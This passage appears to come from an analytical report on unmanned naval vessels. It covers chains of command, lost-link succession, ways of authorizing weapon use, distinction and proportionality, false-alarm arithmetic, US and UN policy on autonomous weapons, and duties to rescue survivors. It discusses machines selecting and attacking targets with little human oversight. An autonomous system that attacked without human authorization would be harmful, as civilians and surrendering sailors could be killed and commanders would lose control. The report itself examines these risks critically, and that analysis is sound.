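Several people have some authority over Seahawk. DVIDS's *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony* (2026) reports that the vessel passed to the administrative control of the Pacific surface force in April. Administrative control covers matters such as staffing and maintenance, not tactical decisions at sea. DVIDS's *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (2026) shows a sailor from USV Division 13 operating Seahawk by local remote control that same month. USV divisions also have their own commanding officers. Rear Admiral Marcos Jasso took command of Carrier Strike Group 9 in June, with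 the Roosevelt as his flagship, according to Naval Surface Force, U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Carrier Strike Group 9 Holds Change of Command* (2026).

The command structure for robotic systems is unsettled. Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* reports that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, has suggested putting them under a single commander. Bradley Martin, a retired navy captain at RAND, warns that this could isolate the vehicles from the sailors who need to learn to use them. He expects the deployment to test how reliably the carrier group can communicate with Seahawk and whether Seahawk should stay close or go over the horizon.

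Distance could become a problem quickly, because Seahawk is slower than the carrier. Suppose the carrier makes 30 knots and Seahawk 20, with antennas 40 and 10 metres above the water. Direct radio between them reaches roughly

4.12 × (√40 + √10) ≈ 39 kilometres

or 21 nautical miles. If they start together, they lose direct contact in about two hours. They would then need a satellite, an aircraft or another ship to relay messages.

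ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* repeats Leidos's claim that Seahawk can maintain control through alternate communications paths. Another path to the same commander helps if a radio fails but not if the controlling ship sinks. In a crewed fleet, the next senior officer takes over, and the other captains can recognize that officer's authority. An unmanned vessel needs a list of successors, a way to verify their messages and a rule for when control passes.

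A timer alone is a poor rule for transferring control, because the vessel can't tell a sunken carrier from one keeping radio silence. If control passed to a destroyer after 30 minutes, a carrier that had been silent for an hour might start giving orders again, and the vessel would have two commanders. The carrier should therefore hand over control before a planned silence. If the carrier were lost unexpectedly, each successor could take control with a signed, numbered message, and the vessel would obey only the commander with the highest number. The old commander would need a new transfer to regain control.

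The successor also needs to know what the vessel is doing. Until the successor has received and confirmed the vessel's orders and recent log, the vessel should keep avoiding collisions but have no permission to attack. Control keys should also expire, in case an enemy captures a ship with a working console. A short expiry limits how long the enemy can use the keys but gives a surviving commander less time to make contact.

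Earlier exercises suggest two possible successors. Janes reports that a centre ashore in San Diego controlled a 2021 exercise with 29 unmanned systems, while the Pacific surface force names a destroyer squadron's commodore as the senior commander afloat. The centre would survive the loss of the carrier but depends on long-distance links, while a destroyer is closer but may itself be under attack.

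Another ship or a centre ashore can take over only if it has a compatible console and someone trained to use it. Putting all the operators on one ship saves bunks, but if that ship sinks and no centre ashore can take over, nobody can command the unmanned vessel and it can only follow its lost-link behaviour.

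## Authorizing the use of weapons

Rules of succession establish who commands an armed vehicle, but the commander must still decide how to authorize attacks. The commander can approve every shot, or describe a kind of target and let the vehicle find and attack it. This choice determines how much a person knows about each attack and whether the vehicle can attack after losing contact.

### Four ways to authorize an attack

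| What a person does | Example | If contact fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each shot | Remotely operated gun on a USV | The vehicle can't fire |
| Watches and can veto | Close-in defence of a ship | The weapon can still fire, unless its settings prevent it |
| Approves a target before launch | Homing torpedo | The attack goes ahead |
| Approves a class of targets in an area and period | Mine | Attacks can continue until the period ends |

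A person who approves each shot can use the latest information. Sparrow and Lucas report that the US Navy tested a USV armed with machine guns, the Spartan Scout, as early as 2002, and that Israel has used an armed, remotely operated boat, the Protector, since 2009.

If a person can veto an attack but doesn't have to approve it, the attack goes ahead when they don't respond. Navies accept this for close-in defences such as Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in 17 seconds, which is too little time for a considered decision. The crew mainly controls the gun by deciding when to put it in automatic mode. Supervision doesn't prevent every mistake. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target, though both aviators survived.

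With a homing torpedo, a submarine's crew chooses a ship and the torpedo finds it by sound. Some torpedoes trail a wire that lets the crew redirect or stop them until it breaks. A homing torpedo may not find the ship the crew chose. In the Second World War, German submarines had orders to dive and stay quiet after firing an early homing torpedo, so that it wouldn't home in on them. The target's surroundings can also change between approval and impact. A USV travelling at 35 knots takes 34 minutes to cover 20 nautical miles, long enough for a ferry to dock beside its target.

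People choose the area and perhaps the period in which a mine operates, and the mine attacks whatever sets it off. An old contact mine will explode against any hull. CAPTOR, a moored weapon that launches a torpedo at enemy submarines, has a much narrower class of targets. Sparrow and Lucas note that the San Remo Manual treats it as arguably a system for delivering a weapon rather than a weapon. For authorization, this classification matters less than the fact that nobody chose the particular submarine.

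A UUV that hunts submarines for a month would have the same kind of authorization as a mine, but over a larger area. Its commander could limit the number of attacks as well as the area, period and class of target. A vehicle with six torpedoes could make the same mistake six times, but if it has to report after each attack, a person has a chance to notice the mistake after the first.

### Four hard cases for distinction

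Distinction, the duty to attack only military objectives, is easier at sea than on land. There are fewer targets, and sensors can usually distinguish warships from merchant ships. Sparrow and Lucas point out that vessels also divide fairly clearly into those that are fighting and those that aren't. A ship's crew act together and share the same danger, so an attacker normally has to judge only the ship, while a soldier on land may have to judge each person in a crowd.

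Some old disguises would also work less well. The law allows a warship to sail under a false flag until it attacks, but a vehicle that recognizes ships by their engine noise or radar outline would not rely on flags. An enemy can still fake electronic signals, as in the NPS hospital-ship mission.

However, the sea has no front line, and merchant ships keep sailing in wartime. Military and civilian vessels are also harder to tell apart when they are small. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for example, use small, fast boats that may look like fishing boats on radar.

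Sparrow and Lucas describe four cases that remain hard, including that of a neutral warship of the same class as an enemy's. The record of past movements needed to tell them apart may exist only ashore. A UUV that has been submerged for a week can't have a record of a neutral frigate leaving port yesterday, so approval to attack a class of warships should last for only a short time.

An enemy ship may also surrender. Crews signal surrender with lights, flags and changes in the ship's behaviour, which software may misread. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a surrender beacon that autonomous weapons could recognize. An enemy could use one to escape, but an unmanned vehicle could hold fire, follow the ship and call for help.

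A beacon would not help a ship that has lost power. The ship may be too badly damaged to fight or signal, and Sparrow and Lucas think that attacking it would then be morally wrong, even if it might be legal. People can sometimes tell when a ship is in this state, but even they find it difficult, because a burning ship may still have a working missile launcher. Orders could require the vehicle to get new permission before it attacks a ship it has already hit.

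Merchant ships are hard to classify because their status depends on what they are carrying or doing. A merchant ship full of enemy troops may be a lawful target, while an identical ship carrying grain to a neutral country is not. A boarding party could search the ship to find out, but an autonomous weapon probably couldn't. A commander should therefore leave merchant ships out of any class of targets the weapon is authorized to attack, and have a person decide on each one.

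Software has become much better at recognizing images since Sparrow and Lucas wrote in 2016. This should help most with warships that look different from each other and least with merchant ships, since the decisive evidence about a merchant ship may be inside its hull.

### Proportionality, enemy deaths and the environment

An attack on a lawful target can still do too much harm. The law on proportionality compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, but Sparrow and Lucas argue that enemy deaths also count ethically. They imagine an attack on a base full of troops who pose no immediate threat, when the attacker knows the enemy has agreed to surrender the next day. The attack would be wrong even if no civilians died.

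An unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV) that is out of contact could make an attack that nobody intends. Suppose a UUV has permission to sink enemy warships in an area for two weeks, and a ceasefire begins on the ninth day. The next ship it finds still has the right class, nationality and position, but there is no longer a good reason to sink it. A shorter approval would reduce this danger. The commander could also require the UUV to come near the surface and listen for a recall before attacking, since listening is less likely than transmitting to reveal its position.

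Sparrow thinks judging proportionality takes an understanding of the world that machines will lack for the foreseeable future, while Lucas thinks machines may eventually do it better than people. They agree that parts of the problem are easier at sea. Fewer civilians are nearby, and a naval battle usually involves fewer units with fewer options, which makes it more plausible that a computer could estimate what an attack would achieve.

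Enemy deaths are harder to predict, however, because a weapon may either damage a ship or sink it. If there is a 60 per cent chance that 10 sailors will die and a 40 per cent chance that 200 will, the expected number is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 200 = 86

Neither outcome is close to the average of 86 deaths. A commander has to decide whether the attack would be worth 200 deaths, and could overlook that question by looking only at the average.

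Environmental damage is another difficulty, because it is hard to predict at sea and hard to weigh. People disagree about the value of a coral reef or a spawning ground, both in itself and for those who depend on it. Sparrow and Lucas conclude that proportionality is harder than distinction for autonomous weapons at sea.

The environmental argument is weaker against planned attacks than its proponents suggest. Neither an autonomous vehicle nor an officer on a ship's bridge can reliably predict the path of an oil spill, but before a planned attack there is time to consult specialists and exclude targets such as loaded tankers near a reef. The argument is much stronger against a vehicle that chooses its own targets during a long patrol, because nobody can assess every possible sinking in advance.

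### Taking more care when no crew is at risk

Attackers must also take all feasible precautions to avoid hitting the wrong target. Feasibility depends partly on the danger to their own people, so Sparrow and Lucas suggest that unmanned vehicles may have to do more than crewed ships. A UUV might have to launch sensor buoys, use active sonar, surface for a better look or wait for a person's approval. In the strongest form of this argument, a fully autonomous attack is unethical because the vehicle could have requested human approval first.

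Sparrow and Lucas reply that a precaution that would probably get the vehicle destroyed may not be feasible, even with nobody aboard, and that losing the vehicle could endanger friendly forces that depend on it. Both replies make sense for a UUV protecting a convoy. They are weak for a cheap USV with replacements nearby, and weaker still for one that its own attack will destroy anyway.

A vehicle could instead request human authorization only when the risk of a mistake exceeds a set limit. Sparrow and Lucas object that estimating this risk may be no easier than identifying the target. For example, software that mistakes a trawler for a missile boat may assign 98 per cent confidence to that identification, in which case the vehicle would not request authorization. Before using such a limit, a navy would have to show in trials that the software's confidence matches how often it is right.

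### Why most suspected enemies may be civilians

A system with impressive accuracy can still be wrong about most of the craft it identifies as hostile. Suppose a USV watches 1,000 craft, of which 5 are hostile and 995 are civilian. Its software flags 99 per cent of the hostile craft and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones. The expected numbers are

5 × 0.99 = 4.95 hostile craft flagged
995 × 0.01 = 9.95 civilian craft flagged

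The share of flagged craft that are civilian is therefore

9.95 / (9.95 + 4.95) ≈ 67 per cent

The software classifies 99 per cent of all craft correctly, but about two in three of the craft it flags are civilian, because civilian craft are so much more common that even a small error rate leads it to flag many of them.

The share of flagged craft that are civilian depends heavily on where the vehicle operates. If half of the 1,000 craft were hostile, that share would be only 1 per cent. An exercise with equal numbers of "enemy" and "civilian" boats could therefore make a vehicle seem safe for a busy strait when it isn't.

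A second check helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The table assumes that the vehicle attacks only craft that pass both checks.

| Second check | Hostile craft attacked | Civilian craft attacked | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.95 | 9.95 | 67% |
| Sensor with the same error rates and independent mistakes | 4.90 | 0.10 | 2% |
| Sensor that repeats one in five of the first sensor's false alarms | 4.90 | 2.07 | 30% |
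| Person who approves 95% of flagged hostile craft and 10% of flagged civilian craft | 4.70 | 1.00 | 17% |

Even the fairly careful person in the last row approves an attack on one civilian craft. They might do better with information the software doesn't have, such as a radio conversation with the crew. A person who sees only the software's conclusion and its "99 per cent accuracy" has little reason to refuse.

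Without a second check, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 3,800 for 95 per cent of flagged craft to be hostile. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need to record no false alarms in about 11,400 independent encounters with civilian craft.

Longer patrols also produce more mistakes. At Hormuz's 2025 average of 138 transits a day, software with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag civilian ships about 41 times in a month, if it checked each transit once. A person should know the expected number of false alarms before approving a class of targets for a month.

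### Arkin's case for using more reliable machines

The roboticist Ronald Arkin would ask whether people make more mistakes than machines. He argues that a machine can wait longer before firing because it doesn't have to protect itself, and that fear and anger don't distort its judgement. He concludes that if machines can follow the laws of war more reliably than people, militaries ought to use them. Sparrow and Lucas acknowledge that this view is attractive to anyone who thinks those laws exist mainly to protect civilians.

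The shooting down of an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz in July 1988 supports the claim about human error. The US cruiser Vincennes fired on the aircraft, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time, and investigators blamed stress and the expectation of an attack. However, the captain of a nearby American frigate had judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The incident shows that a machine's data can be more accurate than a frightened crew's reports, but it doesn't show that a machine would have made a better decision than a good captain.

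Arkin's argument also depends on knowing beforehand that the machine is more reliable. Tests may be able to show this for a narrow task, such as recognizing one class of submarine in open water. Testing whether the machine can recognize a surrendering ship is much harder, because testers have few real examples. An enemy will also look for conditions in which the machine fails, and might find one that could make every vehicle in the fleet mistake a hospital ship for a warship, even if the average error rate is low.

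Extra missions could also cancel out a reduction in wrongful attacks per mission. An autonomous vehicle that makes half as many wrongful attacks per mission as a crewed ship would still make more in total if the navy more than doubled the number of missions.

Arkin compares machines with people, but a navy can also combine them. Software that is good at recognizing civilian ships could block a human's shot without being able to start an attack. A similar system on the Vincennes might have stopped the crew from firing at a climbing airliner. This would provide much of the benefit Arkin wants while still requiring a person to decide on every attack. It wouldn't work for a vehicle that can't contact anyone, or for a defence that has only seconds to react, so his argument is strongest in those two situations.

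Another objection is that making fewer errors than a person would not justify a machine's use of weapons. Sparrow and Lucas raise the possibility that morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, but people fall short of that standard too, so it would also rule out their use of weapons. A better objection is that the laws of war may require a human being to decide, at the time, that a particular attack is justified. If so, an autonomous attack would be wrong even if it hit the right target. Sparrow finds this view more persuasive than Lucas does, and evidence about error rates could not settle their disagreement.

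### Identification and permission in the NPS missions

The NPS researchers avoid relying on a machine's moral judgement by making lethal force depend on two earlier steps. The vehicle has to identify the target, and a person has to give permission. A simplified mission of this kind might be:

| Goal | Next step after success | Next step after failure or a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Track the contact | Goal 2 | Goal 5 |
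| 2. Identify it as hostile | Goal 3 | Goal 5 |
| 3. Get permission to attack | Goal 4 | Goal 5 |
| 4. Attack | Goal 5 | Goal 5 |
| 5. Withdraw and report | Mission complete | Mission abort |

Each goal has three possible outcomes, so this mission has 27 possible runs. Nine include the attack, and all nine require identification and permission first. The main strength of the method is that an officer can check this by hand.

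If Goal 2 said only "identify the contact", the vehicle could correctly identify a hospital ship, count this as a success and ask permission to attack it. A person would probably refuse, but the orders should stop the vehicle before it asks. Countries at war must tell each other the names and descriptions of their hospital ships before using them, so the vehicle can carry a list. It also needs the ships' recent positions if an enemy might make a hospital ship look like a warship.

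Permission to use weapons should apply to one contact for a limited time. If the vehicle loses track of the ship in a crowded channel, it may find a different one when it looks again. Goal 4 therefore needs constraints requiring that the track is unbroken, the permission hasn't expired and the vehicle is still communicating with its supervisor.

These constraints depend on a good communications link, which many USVs have but a submerged UUV usually lacks. Even if the UUV can send a request by acoustic modem, it can't easily send the evidence, so the supervisor may have to decide from a message such as "enemy submarine, 92 per cent confidence". The supervisor would then be unable to check the vehicle's conclusion before approving it.

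A navy could avoid the need for a link by giving permission before the UUV dives. Goal 3 would then succeed whenever the contact matched an approved class, and the table would look the same. But the person would have approved a class of targets instead of a particular attack. The orders should therefore state who gives permission, when, and for what, so that an officer doesn't mistake one arrangement for the other.

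### Meaningful human control

Many diplomats and campaigners call the role that people should keep "meaningful human control". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, urged states to preserve it. The term has no agreed definition, but a reasonable minimum is that a person understands what the weapon may attack, where and when, and has a real opportunity to prevent an attack that they would consider wrong.

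According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the difficulty with autonomous weapons is that the person who activates one may not know exactly which target it will hit, or when and where.

A person's presence at the moment of firing isn't always the best measure of control. An officer who approves a night attack on one pier after studying it for days may have much more control than a tired supervisor who approves a dozen requests from brief text messages, even if the officer's vehicle doesn't communicate on the way there. Approval before launch gives less meaningful control as the orders cover more kinds of targets, a larger area or a longer period, because the officer can foresee less of what will happen.

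### What is public about the strike on Bandar Abbas

The US attack on Bandar Abbas shows that outsiders may learn little about human control. CENTCOM announced the attack in a short post, which JNS's *US uses sea drones in Iran strike for first time* (2026) reproduces. On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs hit the port at the naval base in an attack on a submarine and ship maintenance facility. CENTCOM described the vehicles as one-way attack surface drones and said American forces had never used sea drones in combat before. Military Times' *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (2026) reports that the attack was one of the US strikes that day on dozens of Iranian military targets.

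The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) describes CENTCOM's video, in which a boat approaches a pier where a gantry on rails appears to be holding a miniature submarine. The video ends without an assessment of the damage. The Maritime Executive infers from the daylight attack that the port had become fairly safe for surface craft and a suitable place to try a new weapon.

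None of these accounts explains how people controlled the boats. An operator could have steered each one by video until it hit the pier. The boats could have navigated to coordinates a person had chosen, or used onboard software to recognize the gantry in the last few hundred metres. All three fit the public facts. A person could easily have selected a fixed facility before launch, so the attack didn't require a boat that could choose its own target.

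Anadolu Agency's *US sea drones enter combat* says that the Corsair can carry out missions, including one-way attacks, with limited human intervention. This describes the product in general and doesn't establish how US forces used it that day. In June, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That statement was also general, came before the strike, and didn't mention the Corsairs.

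To judge the authorization, an outsider would need to know who approved the target, when they last checked for civilians, whether anyone could stop the boats and what the boats would have done if they lost contact. The navy's enemies could exploit some of this information, particularly how the boats behave when they lose contact. But CENTCOM could disclose whether a person had selected the facility and could abort the attack, since this would reveal little about how to defeat the boats.

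### US policy in 2026

US Directive 3000.09 requires an appropriate level of human judgement but doesn't fix that level, so a person doesn't have to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt from these approvals.

The directive also excludes mines, but a UUV that waits in an area for enemy ships does much the same job as a mine. A navy shouldn't be able to avoid a review by calling such a vehicle a mobile mine, so definitions matter. Just Security identifies the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means as a critical gap.

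The 90-day period for updating the directive ended on 3 September 2026, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, says the presidential memorandum behind the update calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. Respecting the chain of command is compatible with every arrangement from approving each shot to approving a class of targets, since a commander can lawfully delegate in all of them.

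A targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April points towards more delegation, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. It predicts a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in the terms used here is a move from approval to veto. The doctrine says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, but also that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. Speed is a good reason to delegate defence against missiles, but not to delegate an attack on a ship that a USV has been following for two days.

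The department's projects also don't always follow its existing guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarizes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The sample is small, and it includes early-stage projects and projects that don't involve weapons. Still, a commander can't sensibly approve a class of targets for a system if nobody will track its mistakes.

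The institutions are changing too. A Senate panel approved new rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but a panel can't make law by itself. Two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). A single command could give all the services one standard for authorizing attacks, though it could also spread a bad standard faster.

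### The UN talks after November 2026

International rules could limit these choices, but countries have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for autonomous weapons. They have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions there require consensus, so a few states can block a measure that most support. The general laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons.

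Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol based on those elements. But according to a Washington Post report summarized in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* (2026), the two countries had already weakened the text by securing the removal of requirements that a person verify a target selected by AI and that systems operate predictably and reliably.

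Dropping the verification requirement matters for USVs and UUVs that could select targets themselves. Requiring a person to verify each target before an attack would allow attacks by a USV with a live operator, but would rule out most attacks by a UUV that had lost contact. Without the requirement, indiscriminate attacks are still unlawful, but each navy decides how to ensure that its attacks are discriminate.

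The conference ended early on 21 November with a mandate to continue for two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. According to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, most countries wanted binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. The conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate".

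Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both descriptions are fair, because countries now have a mandate to write an instrument, but the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026, and the states that opposed it can still prevent consensus.

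The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A UUV that attacks warships might avoid the second ban because it targets vessels, even though sailors would die. The restrictions the ICRC has proposed since 2021 include limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of use, which a navy could write into mission orders. They also require that people be able to supervise the weapon and intervene in time. A UUV on a silent patrol couldn't meet that requirement, so a navy bound by it would have to send the vehicle unarmed or make it regain contact before every attack.

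## Rescuing people in the water

A vehicle that sinks a warship may leave dozens of people in the water with no other vessel nearby. An unarmed vehicle may also come across sailors or aviators after an attack or an accident. A crewed ship would normally have a duty to help them, but sailors developed that duty long before uncrewed ships existed.

### Why sailors rescue their enemies

Sparrow and Lucas trace the duty to rescue to the dangers of life at sea. People who abandon ship may be alone in freezing water, thousands of miles from land, and a stranger's ship may be their only hope. A shared expectation of rescue therefore works like insurance. Each crew sometimes takes on the burden of helping others, and everyone who goes to sea is safer as a result.

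Sailors are more likely to need help during a war, when other sailors are less willing to give it. Enemy sailors in the water can no longer fight, so the law protects them from attack. Sparrow and Lucas argue that even in war, vessels must try to rescue people of any nationality if they can do so without endangering themselves.

The insurance argument is weaker for unmanned vehicles because they have no crew to rescue. A navy that replaces its ships with them gains less from mutual rescue, although its other sailors and aviators may still end up in the water. The argument from helplessness is unaffected, because a drowning sailor is equally helpless whether a machine or a crewed ship finds them.

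People have disagreed about whom the duty covers. In September 1942, a German submarine sank the British liner Laconia, then surfaced and began rescuing survivors under a Red Cross flag. An American aircraft attacked it, and Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered his submarines to stop such rescues. Sparrow and Lucas read the philosopher Michael Walzer's discussion of this case as suggesting that the duty covers only noncombatants. They point out that the Second Geneva Convention of 1949 refers specifically to shipwrecked members of the armed forces. The legal duty therefore includes combatants, and the insurance argument gives a moral reason to include them too, since sailors on both sides face the same dangers at sea.

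### What the law requires, and of whom

Sparrow and Lucas cite three treaties, which place the duty on different people.

| Treaty | Whom it binds | What it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second Geneva Convention, Article 18 | The parties to a conflict | Search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick | Applies "after each engagement", and only to what is possible |
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), Article 98 | States, which must impose the duty on the masters of their ships | Help anyone in danger of being lost at sea | No serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers |
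| Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS) | Masters of ships, but not of warships | Go quickly to people in distress | The master may be unable to help, or find it unreasonable |

The Geneva rule matters most in wartime. It covers ships' crews and people from aircraft that come down at sea. Because it binds the parties to the conflict, a navy can't avoid it by classifying its vehicle as a weapon.

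The duty to rescue people in the water is worded to apply "after each engagement", but Sparrow and Lucas find it hard to see why it should lapse before or between battles. They read the phrase as an acknowledgment that ships can rarely rescue people safely while under fire.

The UNCLOS duty to rescue people at sea fits unmanned vehicles less well than crewed ships because it applies through a ship's master. A state could give the duty to the officer who supervises the vehicle, but that officer can't carry it out if the vehicle is out of contact. The vehicle's orders would then have to include the duty.

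### Fewer excuses without a crew

Sparrow and Lucas's argument has five steps:

1. A vessel must try to rescue people lost at sea if it has the means and wouldn't endanger itself or those aboard.
2. The danger that usually excuses a vessel is danger to its crew.
3. An unmanned vehicle has no crew.
4. If it has the means of rescue, it therefore has less excuse than a crewed ship, and may have to help even during a battle.
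5. If it lacks those means, it may have no duty to rescue. People don't object to cruise missiles because they can't pick up survivors.

The second step is open to dispute. UNCLOS lists danger to the ship separately from danger to the crew, and losing the vehicle could cost friendly lives elsewhere. A commander could compare the lives at stake on each side. Counting lives alone, a rescue is worth attempting if

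*n* × *s* > *p* × *f*

where *n* is the number of people in the water, *s* is how much the attempt improves each person's chance of survival, *p* is the added risk of losing the vehicle, and *f* is the number of friendly deaths that its loss would be expected to cause.

Suppose a vehicle protecting a convoy finds six survivors in the water. Attempting a rescue could raise each survivor's chance of living by 50 percentage points, saving three lives on average, but might add a 20 per cent risk of losing the vehicle. The rescue is worth attempting if losing the vehicle would lead to five friendly deaths, since the expected loss is one life, but not if it would lead to 20, since the expected loss is then four.

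For a vehicle patrolling alone, *f* may be close to zero, and the only reasons against the rescue are money and the mission. ABC News' *Unmanned drone boat rescues 2 US crew members after helicopter downed* (2026) cites a market research estimate of about $1.2 million for a Corsair. Sparrow and Lucas expect that it will be hard to persuade other countries to put a machine's safety above human lives, and at that price they are probably right.

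### Leaving out the means of rescue

The fifth step gives designers a reason to leave out rafts and beacons, because a navy has less to answer for when its vehicle carries neither. But what the navy can do after a sinking depends partly on what it chose to put aboard. If it left out a raft to avoid the duty to rescue, it is responsible for being unable to help.

Leaving out a raft for lack of space is different from leaving it out to avoid a duty to rescue people. A small underwater vehicle such as the REMUS 300, for example, has no room for one. One test is whether the designers would have made the same choice if carrying a raft created no duty to use it.

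Sparrow and Lucas also raise a more demanding argument, based on proportionality. Suppose an attack on a warship kills 60 sailors outright and puts 140 in the water, of whom 100 will drown without help but 30 if the attacker leaves rafts. Leaving rafts reduces total deaths from 160 to 90 without changing the military advantage of sinking the ship. They suggest that it might therefore be unethical to deploy an armed autonomous vessel that can't contribute to a rescue.

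There is good reason to expect more of a UUV than of a torpedo or cruise missile, so this argument need not condemn those weapons too, although their victims drown in the same way. A torpedo or missile destroys itself in the attack, but a UUV that has fired one of its six torpedoes is still nearby and may be the only vessel with a record of where the survivors are.

A vehicle that can't lift anyone out of the water may still be able to help in other ways.

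| Action | What the vehicle needs | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | A radio or satellite link | Rescuers know where to start | The transmission may reveal the vehicle |
| Mark the position | A floating beacon | Rescuers can follow the survivors' drift | Space, and some secrecy |
| Drop a raft | A raft and a way to release it | People can get out of the water | More space and weight |
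| Stand by | Fuel and time | Rescuers get up-to-date information | A delayed or abandoned mission |

A report of survivors' position quickly becomes less useful as they drift. If their drift is uncertain by half a knot in any direction, rescuers have to search about 3 square nautical miles after two hours and 28 after six. A beacon that drifts with the survivors keeps that area small.

Larger vehicles can carry the equipment without giving up much of their payload. A 100-pound raft would take up a tenth of a Corsair's. The Business Standard's *What is the sea drone that rescued US helicopter crew?* reports that the US Navy plans to deploy hundreds, and potentially thousands, of Corsairs. They wouldn't all need rafts. In a group of five, one boat could carry rafts while the others reported survivors to it.

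A shortage of equipment does not excuse an attack on survivors. Sparrow and Lucas cite the rule against ordering that there be no survivors. Orders for an armed vehicle should explicitly forbid attacks on rafts and people in the water, because its software might otherwise classify them as small surface contacts.

### The sailor-overboard mission

In *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, NPS researchers Brutzman and McGhee (2019) wrote orders for an unmanned aircraft or USV to find and watch a sailor who has fallen from a ship. The vehicle works alongside the ship's usual emergency procedures, and the crew recovers the sailor.

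The mission has eight numbered steps. The goals and endings below come from Brutzman and McGhee, while the branches are one plausible way of connecting them.

| Phase | Goal | Success | Failure | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1. Deploy and launch | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Locate | 2. Go straight to the sailor's best known position | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Locate | 3. Search, and mark the sailor's position | 4 | 5 | 8 |
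| Track | 4. Track the sailor until safe, without getting in the way | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Finish | 5. Go to the vehicle's recovery point | 6 | 7 | 8 |

The other three steps are ways the mission can end. In step 6, the vehicle has completed its operations and waits for pickup. In step 7, it cannot operate, so it halts and deploys a recovery beacon. In step 8, it has met an unexpected problem and halts to wait for further orders.

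All three endings describe the vehicle's condition, not the sailor's. With these branches, a vehicle that searches without finding the sailor goes to its recovery point and reaches the same successful ending as one that has watched a rescue. An earlier version of the mission, for a single aircraft, had a separate "Sailor Not Found" outcome and an instruction to log and report all search information. The later version should keep both, because the ship's crew need to know which water the vehicle has already searched.

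A vehicle that loses sight of the sailor should search again, so the step from 4 back to 3 makes sense. But it creates a loop, which the NPS rules forbid unless something is certain to end it. A time limit would end the loop, but it would also mean deciding in advance when to give up on a person. When the limit expires, the vehicle should therefore keep searching while it requests a decision from the ship, and stop only if its fuel runs low or a person orders it to.

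The two unsuccessful endings also need changes. A USV that halts to await orders drifts with the wind more than a swimmer does, so it may lose the sailor while it waits. During tracking, it should instead stay close to the sailor if it still can. If it breaks down, its recovery beacon should identify it as a vehicle, or rescuers may follow the beacon instead of the sailor.

Brutzman and McGhee also planned a longer mission for a ship that must respond to a lifeboat and a pirate attack at the same time. The ship can send unmanned vehicles to either or both. The vehicle assigned to the lifeboat finds it, marks it with a beacon, stays nearby and sends periodic reports until another craft relieves it. If fuel runs low, the vehicle can land on the lifeboat, attach itself or drift alongside, and keep a beacon running while its power lasts. A crewed ship would have to leave before running out of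 fuel, so in this case a vehicle can do more because it has no crew.

In the lifeboat mission, if the writer of the orders doesn't specify a failure branch, the vehicle defaults to the same next step whether it succeeds or fails. A vehicle that failed to find the lifeboat could then report a position and mark it with a beacon, sending rescuers to empty water. Orders for a rescue should have a separate failure branch for every goal.

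### The recovery in the Gulf of Oman

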